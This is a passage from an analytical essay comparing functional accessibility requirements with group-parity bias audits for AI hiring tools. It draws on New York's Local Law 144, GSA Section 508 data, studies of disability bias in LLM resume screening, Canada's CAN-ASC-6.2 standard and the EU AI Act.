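The agency relied mainly on complaints to find violations. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025), its commissioner at the time, told the city council that few complaints had arrived and that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination. According to the Comptroller's review, complaints may also have been few because calls did not get through. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 hotline never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt add that one caller was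 told to complain to the employer.

The agency agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to consult the city's technology office. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) points out that the office could have helped earlier, but the agency had seldom asked it. The agency refused to set up a process for finding violations that doesn't depend on complaints.

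Enforcement may be getting tougher. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm's November warning to clients, describes a new commissioner with a larger budget, more staff and an early focus on algorithmic decisions. Under Local Law 144, the city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, but no such fine seems to be public yet. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

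Connecticut drew on New York's law but left out the bias audit. According to Cunningham and Witt, from October 2027 employers there will have to tell applicants the trade name of any tool that substantially influences an employment decision, what the tool is for and what data it analyses. Outsiders will get no pass rates, but the trade name could help with a functional check because an applicant can use it to look up the supplier's conformance report.

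### Reports that suppliers write about themselves

The supplier usually writes the accessibility conformance report, using a template from the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association. For each clause of the standard, the supplier marks the product as supporting, partially supporting or not supporting it, or marks the clause as not applicable, and adds remarks. Some suppliers hire an outside evaluator, but the template does not require one. New York's bias auditors, by contrast, must not work for the employer or the supplier, or have a direct financial interest in either.

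A conformance report can be accurate and still mislead an applicant. The interview tool's supplier could truthfully mark the clause on captions as supported because the video player can display them, even if the employer uploads its questions without captions. The report would also have no row for the speech recogniser's error rate, since the standards don't set a required rate.

Federal agencies read many of these reports because Section 508 requires them to buy accessible technology. The General Services Administration's *FY 2025 Section 508 Assessment Report* records agencies' complaint that suppliers' reports are "inconsistent or unreliable". This is the agencies' opinion, and the assessment gives no measured error rate.

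Agencies seldom find out whether a supplier's conformance report is accurate. In GSA's survey, 48% of agencies almost always included the accessibility requirements when they invited bids for technology, but only 30% almost always checked what the supplier delivered. Half of all agencies checked no more than half of their deliveries. A supplier who exaggerates in a report therefore runs little risk of being caught. GSA is building a central collection of the reports so that agencies don't each have to test the same product. New York has no such collection for its bias audits.

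### How far evaluators agree

Checking a conformance report takes judgement, and two competent people can test the same page and reach different results. In a 2012 study, Giorgio Brajnik, Yeliz Yesilada and Simon Harper asked 25 experienced evaluators to check four web pages against WCAG 2.0. The guidelines' designers had hoped that at least 80% of knowledgeable evaluators would agree on each criterion. Agreement averaged between 70% and 75% and almost never reached 80%. The best method, combining the findings of two experienced evaluators working independently, caught at most 76% of the real problems.

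Four pages are a small sample, and agreement presumably depends on the question. Evaluators should seldom disagree about whether an image has a text description, but whether the description is good enough is a matter of opinion. When a supplier and an outside tester disagree about a clause that requires such a judgment, either could be mistaken. They have little room to disagree about whether the interview questions have captions at all.

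Automatic checkers avoid such disagreements by skipping many questions. In 2013 Markel Vigo, Justin Brown and Vivienne Conway compared six of them and found that none covered more than half of the WCAG 2.0 criteria. Each tool found between 14% and 38% of the violations on the test pages, so a clean result from an older checker is weak evidence that a page conforms. Checkers that use language models can probably assess more, including whether a description matches its picture.

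The EU's system for monitoring public-sector websites and apps uses both approaches. Under the 2016 directive, each member state tests a sample and reports to the European Commission every three years. Most of the sample gets a simplified check, which officials can largely automate, and a much smaller part gets an in-depth inspection against all the requirements. The simplified check can only find failures, so a low failure rate doesn't mean that most sites conform.

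### Results from US agencies

The US government relies on agencies to report on themselves. GSA's latest survey, which it published in March 2026, covers 60 agencies. They stated how many items of each type they own, how many they had tested in the past year and how many of those met every requirement:

| Type of item | Share tested | Share of tested items that fully conform |
|---|---|---|
| Public web pages | 37% | 72% |
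| Intranet pages | 53% | 65% |
| Electronic documents | 25% | 38% |
| Software | 5% | 47% |
| Hardware | 4% | 83% |

Like the bias audits, these figures are weak because most of the data are missing. If 4% of hardware was tested and 83% of that passed, the share of all hardware that conforms could be anywhere from 3% to 99%. For public web pages, the range is 27% to 90%. GSA warns that agencies testing a narrower selection tend to report higher conformance, so untested items probably conform less often than tested ones.

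Agencies also reported on their ten most viewed public pages, which gave them less freedom to choose what to test. Of those pages, 37% fully conformed. Federal News Network's *Five takeaways from GSA’s latest Section 508 assessment* puts the previous year's figure for the most visited public websites at 23%. The increase is weak evidence of progress, because fewer agencies took part in the later survey, and fewer of them said they lacked the resources to test, an answer that GSA counts as zero.

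Outsiders can fill the gap in the web-page data by testing pages themselves. A blind person can open an untested public page with a screen reader and find out whether it works. The U.S. Access Board's *General Services Administration Publishes Annual Governmentwide Section 508 Assessment* (2026) notes that a public data file contains every agency's answers, so a disability organisation could choose an agency that claims high conformance, test its most visited pages and compare the results with the agency's answers. Nobody outside a company can similarly fill the gap that 40 applicants of unknown sex leave in a bias audit.

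### Products the public cannot reach

This advantage disappears when outsiders can't access the product. An agency's intranet, its internal software and much of its equipment are closed to them, so they can't test these, just as they can't calculate the agency's pass rates.

The survey only partly supports the idea that agencies' internal systems are worse because they get less public scrutiny. Among agencies' most viewed pages, 41% of intranet pages fully conformed, slightly more than the 37% of public ones. But 70% of agencies had a standard procedure for testing public pages, compared with 52% for intranet pages and for software, and 30% for hardware. Tests with disabled users were rare throughout, with 17% of agencies running them on public pages before publication and 13% on intranet pages.

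The intranet figures are also somewhat doubtful. Thirty agencies reported a combined 4,701 intranet pages, about 157 each, which seems very few for organisations of their size. Another 22 agencies could not estimate how many they had. Software and hardware are also imperfect examples of closed systems, because GSA's categories include mobile apps and kiosks that the public uses.

Employees who use an intranet can check it themselves. A deaf employee will notice that a training video has no captions, and can complain without any data from the agency. Outside auditors need permission to access the intranet, but a test account is enough for many functional checks and reveals nothing about anyone else. To calculate pass rates, auditors would need personal data about every applicant.

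The interview tool is neither fully public nor fully closed. Applicants enter by invitation, usually once, and under pressure to do well. They can see some of what matters but not the rest:

| Question about the interview tool | What the checker needs | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Do the questions have captions, and can applicants type their answers? | An invitation or a test account | Any applicant |
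| Did the recogniser transcribe an answer correctly? | The text that went to the scoring model | The employer and supplier, unless the tool shows it to applicants |
| Does the same answer get the same score under a different name? | A way to submit many answers and see the scores | The supplier, or a researcher with test access |
| What is each group's pass rate? | Every result, with group labels | The employer, for applicants whose group is known |

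An outside auditor can't check whether the tool receives each person's answer accurately, even though this is a functional requirement. How easily outsiders can check a requirement depends mostly on whether users can see the result. Functional requirements about captions, keyboards and typed answers are easy to check, but those about what an AI component does with the user's input often aren't. A contract could change that by requiring the tool to show applicants their transcripts before they submit.

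### Testing parity without the records

Outsiders can learn something about group differences without the employer's records by submitting matched inputs and comparing the results. Researchers have done this by buying pairs of identical adverts from Meta, and by sending employers cover letters that did or did not mention a disability. The method works best where inputs are cheap and results come back quickly.

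Video interviews are hard for an outside auditor to test. Detecting a difference between pass rates of 40% and 50% would take about 780 actors, and an employer would probably notice that many applying for the same job. The auditor could use fewer actors by matching their answers closely, but the test would still measure only how the tool treats identical answers given by people with different voices and faces, not how many real applicants pass.

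A lawsuit can force a company to hand over its records, but slowly. Derek Mobley sued Workday, a large supplier of hiring software, in 2023. He alleges that its screening led companies to reject him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. Dunham reports that the case was still in court in June 2026.

Better access would help auditors check both forms of requirement. Local Law 144 doesn't specify what access an auditor must have, and Gerchick and colleagues note that auditors have often struggled to get the data they thought they needed. One proposal they discuss would let auditors run any test they like on a system through a remote connection, without seeing the supplier's code or model. With such a connection to the interview tool, a disability organisation could use recordings of people with dysarthria to work out for itself how many points each speaker loses because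 of the recogniser's mistakes.

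## What each form leaves uncovered

Even an auditor with full access to an interview tool can check only what the requirement specifies. Functional requirements address whether people can use a system, so they cover little of what the system then decides or writes about those people. Group-parity requirements compare results for listed groups, so they miss anyone who is left out of the count or whose group isn't listed.

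### A usable tool that marks people down

Someone can complete every step of an application without difficulty and still be rejected because of how software judges their CV. In *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) made two versions of a disabled graduate student's CV. One had four extra items that each mentioned disability: a finalist's place for a leadership award, a $2,000 scholarship, a student panel and membership of a student association. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, ranked the two versions for a real research job, ten times for each of six wordings. The researchers repeated the trials with a customised GPT-4 instructed to avoid prejudice against disabled people.

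| Disability in the fuller CV | Times GPT-4 ranked it first | Times the customised version ranked it first |
|---|---|---|
| "Disability" in general | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Blindness | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Depression | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Deafness | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Autism | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Total | 15 of 60 | 37 of 60 |

The two CVs were identical except that one included more, so that one should have ranked first every time. Extra awards unrelated to disability did not lower a CV's ranking. GPT-4 often called the candidate's research narrow, although both CVs listed the same research.

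The instructions helped a great deal with deafness but not at all with depression. The disabled candidate was stronger in every trial, so the experiment can't show whether the instructions made GPT-4 fairer or just more favourable to any mention of disability. One CV and one job are also weak evidence about hiring in general, and GPT-4 is long out of date.

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, ran a much larger test, with 29 models and 177 occupations. Their artificial CVs stated each candidate's sex, race and disability status outright, so the test is not an exact repeat. Each model chose one candidate from each of 70,800 pairs, and the researchers separated the effect of each characteristic from that of qualifications.

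Twenty of the models had gone through instruction tuning, which trains a language model to follow instructions and human preferences. These models chose disabled candidates 6% less often than otherwise identical candidates without a disability, so a disabled candidate wins about 48 times in 100 against an equally qualified one. They chose Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and women 13% more often than men. Human employers showed a much larger gap in earlier field experiments, giving disabled applicants 41% fewer positive responses.

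A 6% penalty is an impact ratio of 0.94, which easily passes the four-fifths rule. But an applicant may face several screens, and four in a row with that ratio would give a combined ratio of about 0.78, below the rule's 0.8 threshold. The 6% is also an average, and some tuned models favoured disabled candidates. Because disability was a single yes-or-no item, these results cannot show whether autistic candidates still fare worse than blind candidates.

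Wang and colleagues compared ten pairs of raw and tuned models and found that tuning more than doubled the disability penalty. They suspect the tuning data caused the increase. Olmo 3 was the only model family they tested whose training data are fully public, and in its safety data, material advocating a group's equality was 40% less common for disability than for race. Their explanation is plausible, but a pattern in one family's data doesn't prove the cause.

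Forcing a model to pick one of two CVs may also exaggerate small preferences. *Beyond the Name* (2026), a study of ethnic background in CVs, reports that the results of paired comparisons depend heavily on the forced choice and on the order of the CVs. When models only had to decide whether to shortlist each candidate, most shortlisted everyone. When they gave marks out of 100, any common effect of ethnic background was below 0.13 points. Wang and colleagues randomised the order, which controls for position but not for the forced choice. But an employer who picks 20 people from 1,000 also has to choose between candidates, so a slight preference could matter there and not in a lenient first screen.

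Declining to disclose a disability may not improve a candidate's chance of being chosen. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, had five small models choose among three candidates who differed only in their answer to a question about disability. All five models most often chose the candidate who reported no disability. GPT-4o-mini chose the candidate who declined to answer less often than the one who disclosed a disability.

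A functional requirement can state that an applicant who leaves that question blank must get the same result as one who answers it. The supplier can meet this requirement and fix the problem by never passing the answer to the model.

Removing identifying information doesn't work for the CV itself. *Beyond the Name* shows that models could still infer ethnic background from a CV's prose after the researchers had removed the identifying fields, and models can infer a disability in the same way. Deleting every line that mentions disability would also take an award and a scholarship off the student's CV in Glazko's experiment. A wider rule that mentioning a disability must never lower a score would cover the CV, but that rule is a ban on direct discrimination.

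In June 2026, a federal judge in California let one plaintiff's disability claim of this kind proceed against Workday (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). The claim alleges proxy discrimination, meaning discrimination through a characteristic that tends to go with a disability. The judge found the allegations sufficient to proceed but did not decide whether they were true.

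### Stereotypes in well-formatted text

A model can demean a job candidate in a summary that works perfectly with a screen reader. In *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) had six models write 2,820 conversations between two hiring managers about candidates for a teaching or software job. Most of the candidates were blind, were autistic or had cerebral palsy, and their gender, nationality and caste varied.

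At least one of eight harms, such as doubting a candidate's independence or valuing them mainly as a sign of diversity, appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates. One model produced the claim that blindness would make a candidate "more cautious and detail-oriented". Widely used content filters flagged none of the conversations.

The definitions of harm are broad, though. They cover the remark that candidates with the right tools can be as productive as anyone else, which many readers would take as support. The prompts also drew attention to the disability. The 99.7% figure is probably a better measure of how readily models comment on disability than of how often they would hurt a real applicant.

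The closest functional fix is a rule that a summary must say nothing about an applicant's abilities that the application does not support. This stretches the functional form, since the applicant lacks no ability that the software needs, but a tester can check each summary without comparing groups. The rule would prohibit the claim about blindness and caution, but not a true remark made in a patronising tone. Phutane and colleagues trained a small model to detect all eight harms. It could help sort large numbers of summaries, but people would still have to judge the borderline ones.

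Parity requirements would miss most of this too. A flattering stereotype may leave a group's pass rate unchanged or even raise it.

### When no ability is missing

No functional requirement covers a tool that favours some names over others. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models for racial bias, using 24,024 pairs of CVs for each. The direction of the bias reversed from one generation of models to another. Models that favoured white-sounding names also tended to favour male ones. An employer who tested last year's model therefore can't assume that its replacement is biased in the same direction, or that it is unbiased.

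Functional wording helps only when a system discriminates because it lacks an input it needs. Suppose the interview tool's identity check requires an applicant's ears and hairline to be visible, so it rejects a Muslim woman in a headscarf and a Sikh man in a turban. The employer can fix this without mentioning religion by requiring the check to accept anyone whose ears and hair are covered. This fix works, as a rule on skin reflectance can, because someone knows what the camera needs.

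### Alternatives that are slower or worse

The shortest form of functional requirement specifies only that another mode must exist, and D.K. had one by her own account. According to the *Complaint of Discrimination*, Intuit told her she could turn on subtitles in HireVue's software, but she found no such option. She used Chrome's automatic captions instead, which made more mistakes when the interviewer used complicated words.

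The fix is to limit how much worse the alternative may be. This works well for recorded questions, since a contract can reasonably demand error-free captions.

Time limits are harder to get right. Intuit told applicants in its invitation that it timed the questions to see how they found answers under pressure. A rule that doubles the time for typed answers would suit a fast typist but still exclude someone who selects letters with a single switch. Removing the limit is safer unless the job requires speed. If a speech recogniser transcribes the answers, a maximum error rate is the right fix in principle, but checking it can require testing with hundreds of speakers.

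### "Simpler and easier"

An employer can replace this vague criterion for cognitive accessibility with specific tasks that applicants should be able to do, such as replaying each question, reading it in writing, practising before recording and taking a break without losing their answers. The employer could also ask 20 people with dyslexia, attention disorders or intellectual disabilities to restate each question, and rewrite any that more than two of them misunderstand.

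These clauses are easy to test and would help many people, but they would not help an applicant whose difficulty is not on the list.

A test that is easy to understand may also measure the wrong thing. In October the ACLU (2026) asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Emotify, a hiring test in which applicants match faces to descriptions of emotions. The ACLU alleges that the test closely mirrors clinical tests for autism and may screen out qualified autistic people. If so, an autistic applicant could understand every instruction and still fail. The cognition criterion does not cover whether the job requires the skill being tested.

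### Applicants who give up

The result of a parity calculation depends on which people it counts. Suppose 30 deaf applicants start an interview that has no captions. Twenty give up, and 5 of the remaining 10 pass. Every hearing applicant finishes, and half pass. Both groups have a 50% pass rate among applicants who finish, but among all who start, the rate for deaf applicants is only about 17%.

| Who counts | Deaf pass rate | Hearing pass rate | Impact ratio |
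|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who finished | 5 of 10, or 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| Applicants who started | 5 of 30, or 17% | 50% | 0.33 |

An employer who counts only the applicants who finished sees identical pass rates, because the deaf applicants most hurt by the missing captions did not finish. Counting everyone who started reveals the problem, and the evidence is strong even with only 30 deaf applicants. If each had a 50% chance of passing, five or fewer would pass only about once in 6,000 tries.

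The best fix is to count everyone who starts and treat giving up as failing, which works if the employer knows who is deaf. But people who quit at the first question may never reach a form that asks about disability, and US employers generally aren't allowed to ask before the interview. If only the ten who finish fill in the form, the other 20 are counted as unknown status, and the ratio for known deaf applicants returns to 1.0.

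The employer could instead count how many people leave at each step, which requires no labels. This works for barriers that affect many applicants, but 20 departures from a pool of 4,000 are only 0.5%, too few to notice.

A count of applicants cannot include people who decide not to apply. If another 20 deaf people read that the job requires a video interview and don't apply, then 5 of 50 interested deaf people have passed, and the ratio is 0.2.

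### Characteristics nobody listed

A tool can meet parity for every listed group and still disadvantage people by a characteristic not on the list, such as caste. New York City's Local Law 144 doesn't require figures on caste, and Phutane and colleagues note that industry benchmarks largely overlook it, despite well-documented disparities in hiring. In the conversations they studied, harms such as tokenism rose by 10% to 51% when a disabled candidate also had a marginalised gender or caste.

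Adding caste to the list works only if applicants disclose their caste and enough of them apply. A better fix is the kind of matched test that outside auditors use, with several hundred invented CVs containing details that suggest different castes. This requires no disclosure, and the tester can create as many CVs with a rare combination of characteristics as the test needs.

Such a test measures only the reaction to the details the tester chose, not to everything that might reveal a real applicant's caste. It also covers only the characteristics that someone thought to include. Wang and colleagues suggest that personality, social class and language variety might matter as well, and the list could go on indefinitely.

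### Equally bad for everyone

A useless tool can come closer to parity than a good one. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the raw models came closer to parity than the tuned ones, with average differences of only a few per cent by sex, race or disability. But their choices also had almost nothing to do with qualifications. A statistic measuring how well the candidates' characteristics explained the choices, where 0 means not at all, was about 0 for the raw models and 0.29 for the tuned ones. An employer who picked the model with the smallest gaps would have ended up with one that chose almost at random.

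Requiring a minimum level of performance for every group fixes this and removes the incentive to level down. It works when someone can independently establish the right answer, as a human transcriber can for speech recognition, but it works poorly for hiring decisions, which have no such check.

### The Intuit and HireVue complaint

D.K.'s case raises several of these problems, and its central facts are still in dispute. She alleges violations of the ADA, Title VII and Colorado's anti-discrimination law. By her account, she warned the chair of Intuit's accessibility team in 2023 that HireVue's platform might exclude disabled applicants, and never heard of any action. The assessment she took the following year lasted about three hours and included roughly a dozen video questions. Intuit rejected her in August 2024. Six weeks later she received feedback advising "more concise and direct answers",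 and she believed from the sender's address and the generic wording that HireVue's software had written it.

Both companies deny the claims. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive, a trade publication, that "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment". Intuit's spokesperson called the allegations "entirely without merit" and said the company provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

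No agency appears to have published a finding in D.K.'s case. The summary by the legal group Public Justice, *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, gives no outcome, and HRExaminer's *What's Up with AI and HR Tech Litigation?* notes that outsiders can see little of a case before an administrative agency. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the EEOC told its offices in September 2025 to close their investigations of disparate-impact charges, and it closed charges that relied on that theory alone. D.K. also alleges that Intuit refused an accommodation, so the instruction may not have ended her case.

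Under a functional requirement, the dispute is about whether D.K. could take in the questions and whether her answers came through accurately. Her account of the captions doesn't depend on who or what scored her, so it could be right even if Friedman is right about the AI. Her emails with Intuit and a copy of the interview as it stood in 2024 could probably settle the dispute. But if the captions had been perfect and a manager had watched the recording and mistaken her accent for poor communication, she would have had a usable interview and still have lost the promotion because of her disability.

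A parity requirement would cover that manager as well as a faulty speech recogniser, because it concerns only how often deaf or Indigenous applicants pass. But the pass rates would probably prove nothing here. The complaint alleges, "upon information and belief", that the people Intuit hired were not deaf or Indigenous, or not both. If D.K. was the only deaf Indigenous applicant, that group's pass rate was 0%, and it would have been 0% even if she had lost fairly. The research she cites on speech recognisers supports her only if a speech recogniser processed her answers, and HireVue's denial puts that in doubt.

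D.K. would at least be counted because she finished the interview, but a deaf colleague who closed the window at the first question without subtitles might not be counted.

### Which form catches which harm

The table shows what each form catches as people usually write it, without the repairs.

| Harm | Functional requirement | Group-parity requirement |
|---|---|---|
| No captions, or no way to type | Catches it on a single copy of the tool | Misses it if people give up uncounted |
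| An alternative that is slow or inaccurate | Misses it without a limit on time or errors | Catches it only in large groups with known labels |
| Questions that are hard to understand | Rarely catches it, because the criterion is vague | Catches it only in large groups with known labels |
| A test of a skill the job doesn't need | Misses it | May show a gap if the affected group is listed |
| A lower ranking for a CV that mentions disability | Misses it | Catches a large gap if disability is listed, but the four-fifths rule allows a 6% penalty |
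| A preference by race, sex or religion | Misses it unless it works through a missing input | Catches it for listed groups |
| Stereotyped summaries | Misses them | Misses them unless pass rates change |
| Bias by an unlisted characteristic, such as caste | Catches only barriers to use | Misses it |
| A tool that is equally bad for everyone | Catches steps that people cannot complete, but not worthless scores | Misses it |

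## Standards and laws that use both forms

Each form misses harms that the other catches, so an obvious response is to require both. A Canadian standard does this for disabled people, and the European Union's AI Act does something similar for systems it classes as high-risk. US federal policy has instead kept its functional requirements and withdrawn support for comparisons between groups.

### Accessible tools and accessible output

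Accessibility Standards Canada, a federal agency, published *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (CAN-ASC-6.2:2025) in December 2025. The standard is voluntary, though the agency can recommend it to the minister responsible for federal accessibility law.

Clause 10, the functional half, requires AI systems, the tools people use to build and run them, and the systems' output to meet the relevant clauses of EN 301 549, in the 2021 edition that Canada has adopted. A web page written by a language model must therefore meet the same clauses as one written by a person. The rule on tools protects staff as well as customers. For example, a blind analyst who monitors an interview tool's pass rates should be able to use the monitoring software with a screen reader.

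Clause 10 also says that organisations "shall" meet the functional performance statements, such as usage without vision. The European drafters had rewritten those statements so that nobody would need to test them. Canada has made them compulsory for anyone who claims to follow the standard but has not added a test, so a buyer and a supplier can still disagree about whether a chatbot meets a given statement.

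The clause repeatedly lists the parts of EN 301 549 that matter most, but each list omits the part on voice calls, which requires automated telephone services to offer a route that does not require hearing or speech. A more general sentence about "relevant clauses" probably makes this rule apply to organisations that create AI systems, but a company that only buys a telephone agent could argue that the rule does not apply to it.

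### Comparable performance without a number

Clause 11 contains the comparative requirement. Organisations must tune AI systems to perform "comparably" for disabled people and others in accuracy, reliability and robustness, and must report disaggregated results for disabled people. This group-parity requirement compares how well the system works for each group, not how many people pass. The clause specifies no statistic, tolerance or minimum.

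Suppose a speech recogniser gets 5% of words wrong for applicants without disabilities. The supplier also tests it on 100 disabled people who each say the same amount. It gets 5% wrong for the 95 whose speech is typical and 50% wrong for the five who have severe dysarthria, so the average for disabled people is 7.25%. Assessors might disagree about whether that is comparable, because the gap is about two percentage points but the error rate is 45% higher. The supplier could also report 7.25% as its disaggregated result, which would hide the recogniser's failure for the five people with dysarthria, because the clause does not say how finely to divide disabled people.

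Clause 11 forbids AI systems from repeating stereotypes or misinformation about disabled people, a harm that both forms usually miss. The ban would cover a summary that calls blind candidates more cautious than others.

### Harm to people far from the average

The standard's most distinctive part is its definition of "statistical discrimination". Economists use this phrase for judging a person by the average of their group, as when an employer assumes that a young woman will soon leave to have children. Accessibility Standards Canada uses it for the harm that statistical reasoning does to people who are far from the average in the data. According to the definition, proportional representation in the data cannot remedy this harm.

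Suppose the interview tool learns from 1,000 past applicants, ten of whom typed their answers with a single switch. Switch users also make up 1% of future applicants, so the data represent them in exact proportion. Among the other 990, people who answer slowly tend to do the job badly, so a model that uses response time classifies more of them correctly. Among the switch users, response time doesn't predict job performance. The model that uses it rejects all ten for answering slowly, although five would have done the job well.

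| Correct decisions | Other applicants (990) | Switch users (10) | Everyone (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that uses answering time | 891 | 5 | 896 |
| Model that ignores answering time | 792 | 8 | 800 |

A developer who wants the most correct decisions will choose the model that uses time, even though it does no better than chance for switch users. Collecting ten times as much data in the same proportions would not change the choice, because every figure would grow tenfold. The model that ignores time gets three more decisions right among switch users and 99 fewer among everyone else, so the developer would choose it only if each switch user counted more than 33 times as much as anyone else. Even that weighting would not help an applicant who is unusual in some way unrelated to time.

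A better option for the developer is to have the model ignore time only for applicants who use a switch. But this requires a label identifying those applicants, which they may not want to give, and more than ten examples for the model to learn what does predict their performance.

The definition overstates the problem by calling statistical reasoning "inaccurate or wrong" for people who are not average. Fine-tuning on atypical speech helped the worst-served speakers most, but their error rate stayed high, so the standard is right that data alone will not protect everyone.

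### A decision without the AI

If better data cannot fix the problem for some people, they need an alternative to the model. Clause 11.2.6 forbids organisations from subjecting disabled people to AI-assisted decisions without their informed consent and access to an equivalent alternative. Clause 11.4.3 lets clients, employees and anyone else affected by a decision request a process without AI, or one in which a person directly oversees the AI and verifies its decision.

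This clause applies a functional requirement to the decision itself. The accessibility criteria require a mode that works without sight or speech, and this clause requires one that works for people who do not resemble those in the training data. An annex gives an example using face data from 100,000 people, more than 90% of whom have no disability. An airline may use the data to help staff check passports if staff can also identify passengers themselves without delay. A building's operator may not use it to control a door if people have no other way in.

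Clause 11.4.3 has the usual advantages of a functional requirement. A single refused request shows a breach, so nobody has to calculate a rate. Any applicant can use the clause without disclosing a disability or giving a reason, which is not true of most accommodation duties. If an employer offered the choice only to disabled applicants, choosing the human route would reveal a disability.

It is less clear that the alternative will be fairer. The standard defines an equivalent alternative by its availability, timeliness, cost and convenience, not the quality of the decision. Human employers showed a much larger bias against disabled applicants in field experiments than the tuned language models did in Wang and colleagues' test. The studies differ too much to compare directly, but they are a good reason to doubt that a human reviewer is always the safer choice. To address this, the standard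 requires reviewers to have expertise in disabled people's needs. Applicants still have to choose without knowing which process would be fairer to them.

Offering a human alternative works best where the AI's weakness is obvious. In one of the standard's examples, exam software watches students through a camera and may treat a blind student's eye movements as suspicious, so the student can ask for a human supervisor instead. In another, deaf people must be able to refuse an AI sign language interpreter and get a human one without penalty.

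Employers will worry about the cost of human review. If 4,000 people apply and 5% ask for a half-hour review, reviewers need 100 hours. If half of the applicants ask, reviewers need 1,000 hours, and the employer may struggle to keep human review as quick as the AI.

### Process instead of precision

Clause 11 is deliberately vague. In the standard's introduction, Accessibility Standards Canada accepts that testable, precise specifications best support compliance, but argues that "technical precision would not address this diversity" among disabled people or keep pace with AI. The standard therefore focuses on processes and intended outcomes, and leaves more precise guidance for later parts.

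A fixed number leaves some people out, as the minimum letter size in EN 301 549 leaves out people who need larger print. But vague wording is a problem in a standard that assessors may use to certify conformance. With the present wording, they could confidently certify conformance with some requirements but would have to guess about the rest.

| Requirement | What an assessor can check | What remains open |
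|---|---|---|
| Output meets EN 301 549 (10.2) | Keyboard access, contrast, text alternatives | How accurate AI captions must be |
| Comparable performance (11.1.2) | Whether the organisation compared results | How close is close enough |
| Disaggregated results (11.1.3) | Whether the organisation reported them | How finely to divide disabled people |
| Alternative decision process (11.4.3) | Whether a person who asks gets one, and how soon | Whether its decisions are any better |
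| Checks by neutral experts before purchase (12.6.4) | Who the experts are and what stake they have | What counts as passing |
| Public registry of harms (12.8.2) | Whether it exists and people can read it | How much harm is too much |

Process requirements can still produce testable ones. Clause 12.8.3 requires organisations to work with national disability organisations to set thresholds for unacceptable harm. An employer and a disability organisation could agree that the recogniser must get at least 90% of words right for every listed kind of speech, and write that into the contract. The standard does not currently require organisations to publish such thresholds before testing. If it did, it could keep its flexibility and give assessors something to measure.

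The registry would benefit outsiders. It must record contested decisions and reported barriers, including those from decisions of low and medium impact. This requirement is meant to address cumulative harm, where many small disadvantages add up, as they can when an applicant goes through several screenings in a row. One employer's registry cannot show that pattern, so the standard also requires organisations to submit their entries to a shared system once one exists.

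### Two tracks in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers accessibility and bias in separate articles. Under Article 16, the supplier of a high-risk system must ensure that it meets accessibility requirements in accordance with the EU's two accessibility directives. Under Article 10, the supplier must examine its training, validation and test data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps against any it finds.

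Hiring tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates count as high-risk AI under draft guidelines that the European Commission published in 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*. Angene (2026) points out in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a tool can qualify even if a person makes the final decision. This classification is harder to avoid than New York City's Local Law 144, under which many employers can decide that their tool is not covered.

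Neither track applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July 2026 amending law, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The stated reasons include delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. A system on the market by the starting date falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer could therefore use an interview tool marketed in early 2027 for years without either duty applying.

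Lawyers and campaigners disagree about which AI systems the Act's accessibility duty covers. The European Disability Forum's *AI Act Implementation Toolkit* (2025) treats accessibility as mandatory for every high-risk system. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act*, a law firm's briefing, applies the duty only to systems already covered by EU accessibility law, and its examples are consumer devices, self-service terminals, travel booking, banking and online shopping. On that view, a private employer's interview tool may have no accessibility duty under the Act. The Forum's interpretation seems better to me in one respect, because it means the article adds to existing law instead of repeating it, but the words "in accordance with" fit either interpretation.

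Even under the Forum's interpretation, suppliers can use EN 301 549 to show that they comply, and its testable clauses might not require a browser-based interview to accept typed answers.

Article 10's bias provisions require a supplier to examine its data for bias and act on what it finds. This is not quite a group-parity requirement, because the article specifies no statistic and sets no limit on differences between groups. The examination also covers the supplier's own data, not the pass rates at a particular employer.

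The July amendment made it easier to obtain the labels that such work needs. A new Article 4a lets suppliers use sensitive data, including data on disability, to find and correct bias when no other data will do. They must restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete it afterwards. Employers who use a high-risk system may now do the same, but the European Union added that this permission "does not create any obligation" to look for bias. Suppliers do have that duty, but they usually lack the applicants' labels, and the rule against sharing seems to stop employers from passing on any they collect.

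The European Disability Forum's *6 ways the AI Omnibus weakens protections for persons with disabilities* objects that the change exposes sensitive data to many more organisations without individual consent. It also criticises a new limit on equality bodies, the public agencies that enforce discrimination law. These bodies could originally have demanded documents directly from suppliers and employers, but now have to go through the authorities that supervise the AI market. Those authorities must obtain the documents where necessary, so equality bodies can still get them, but with an extra step.

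The European Disability Forum argues that some uses of AI are wrong even when the system is accessible and unbiased. The Act bans a few of these uses, and such bans don't need to specify a mode of operation or compare groups. For example, employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons.

### The United States after disparate impact

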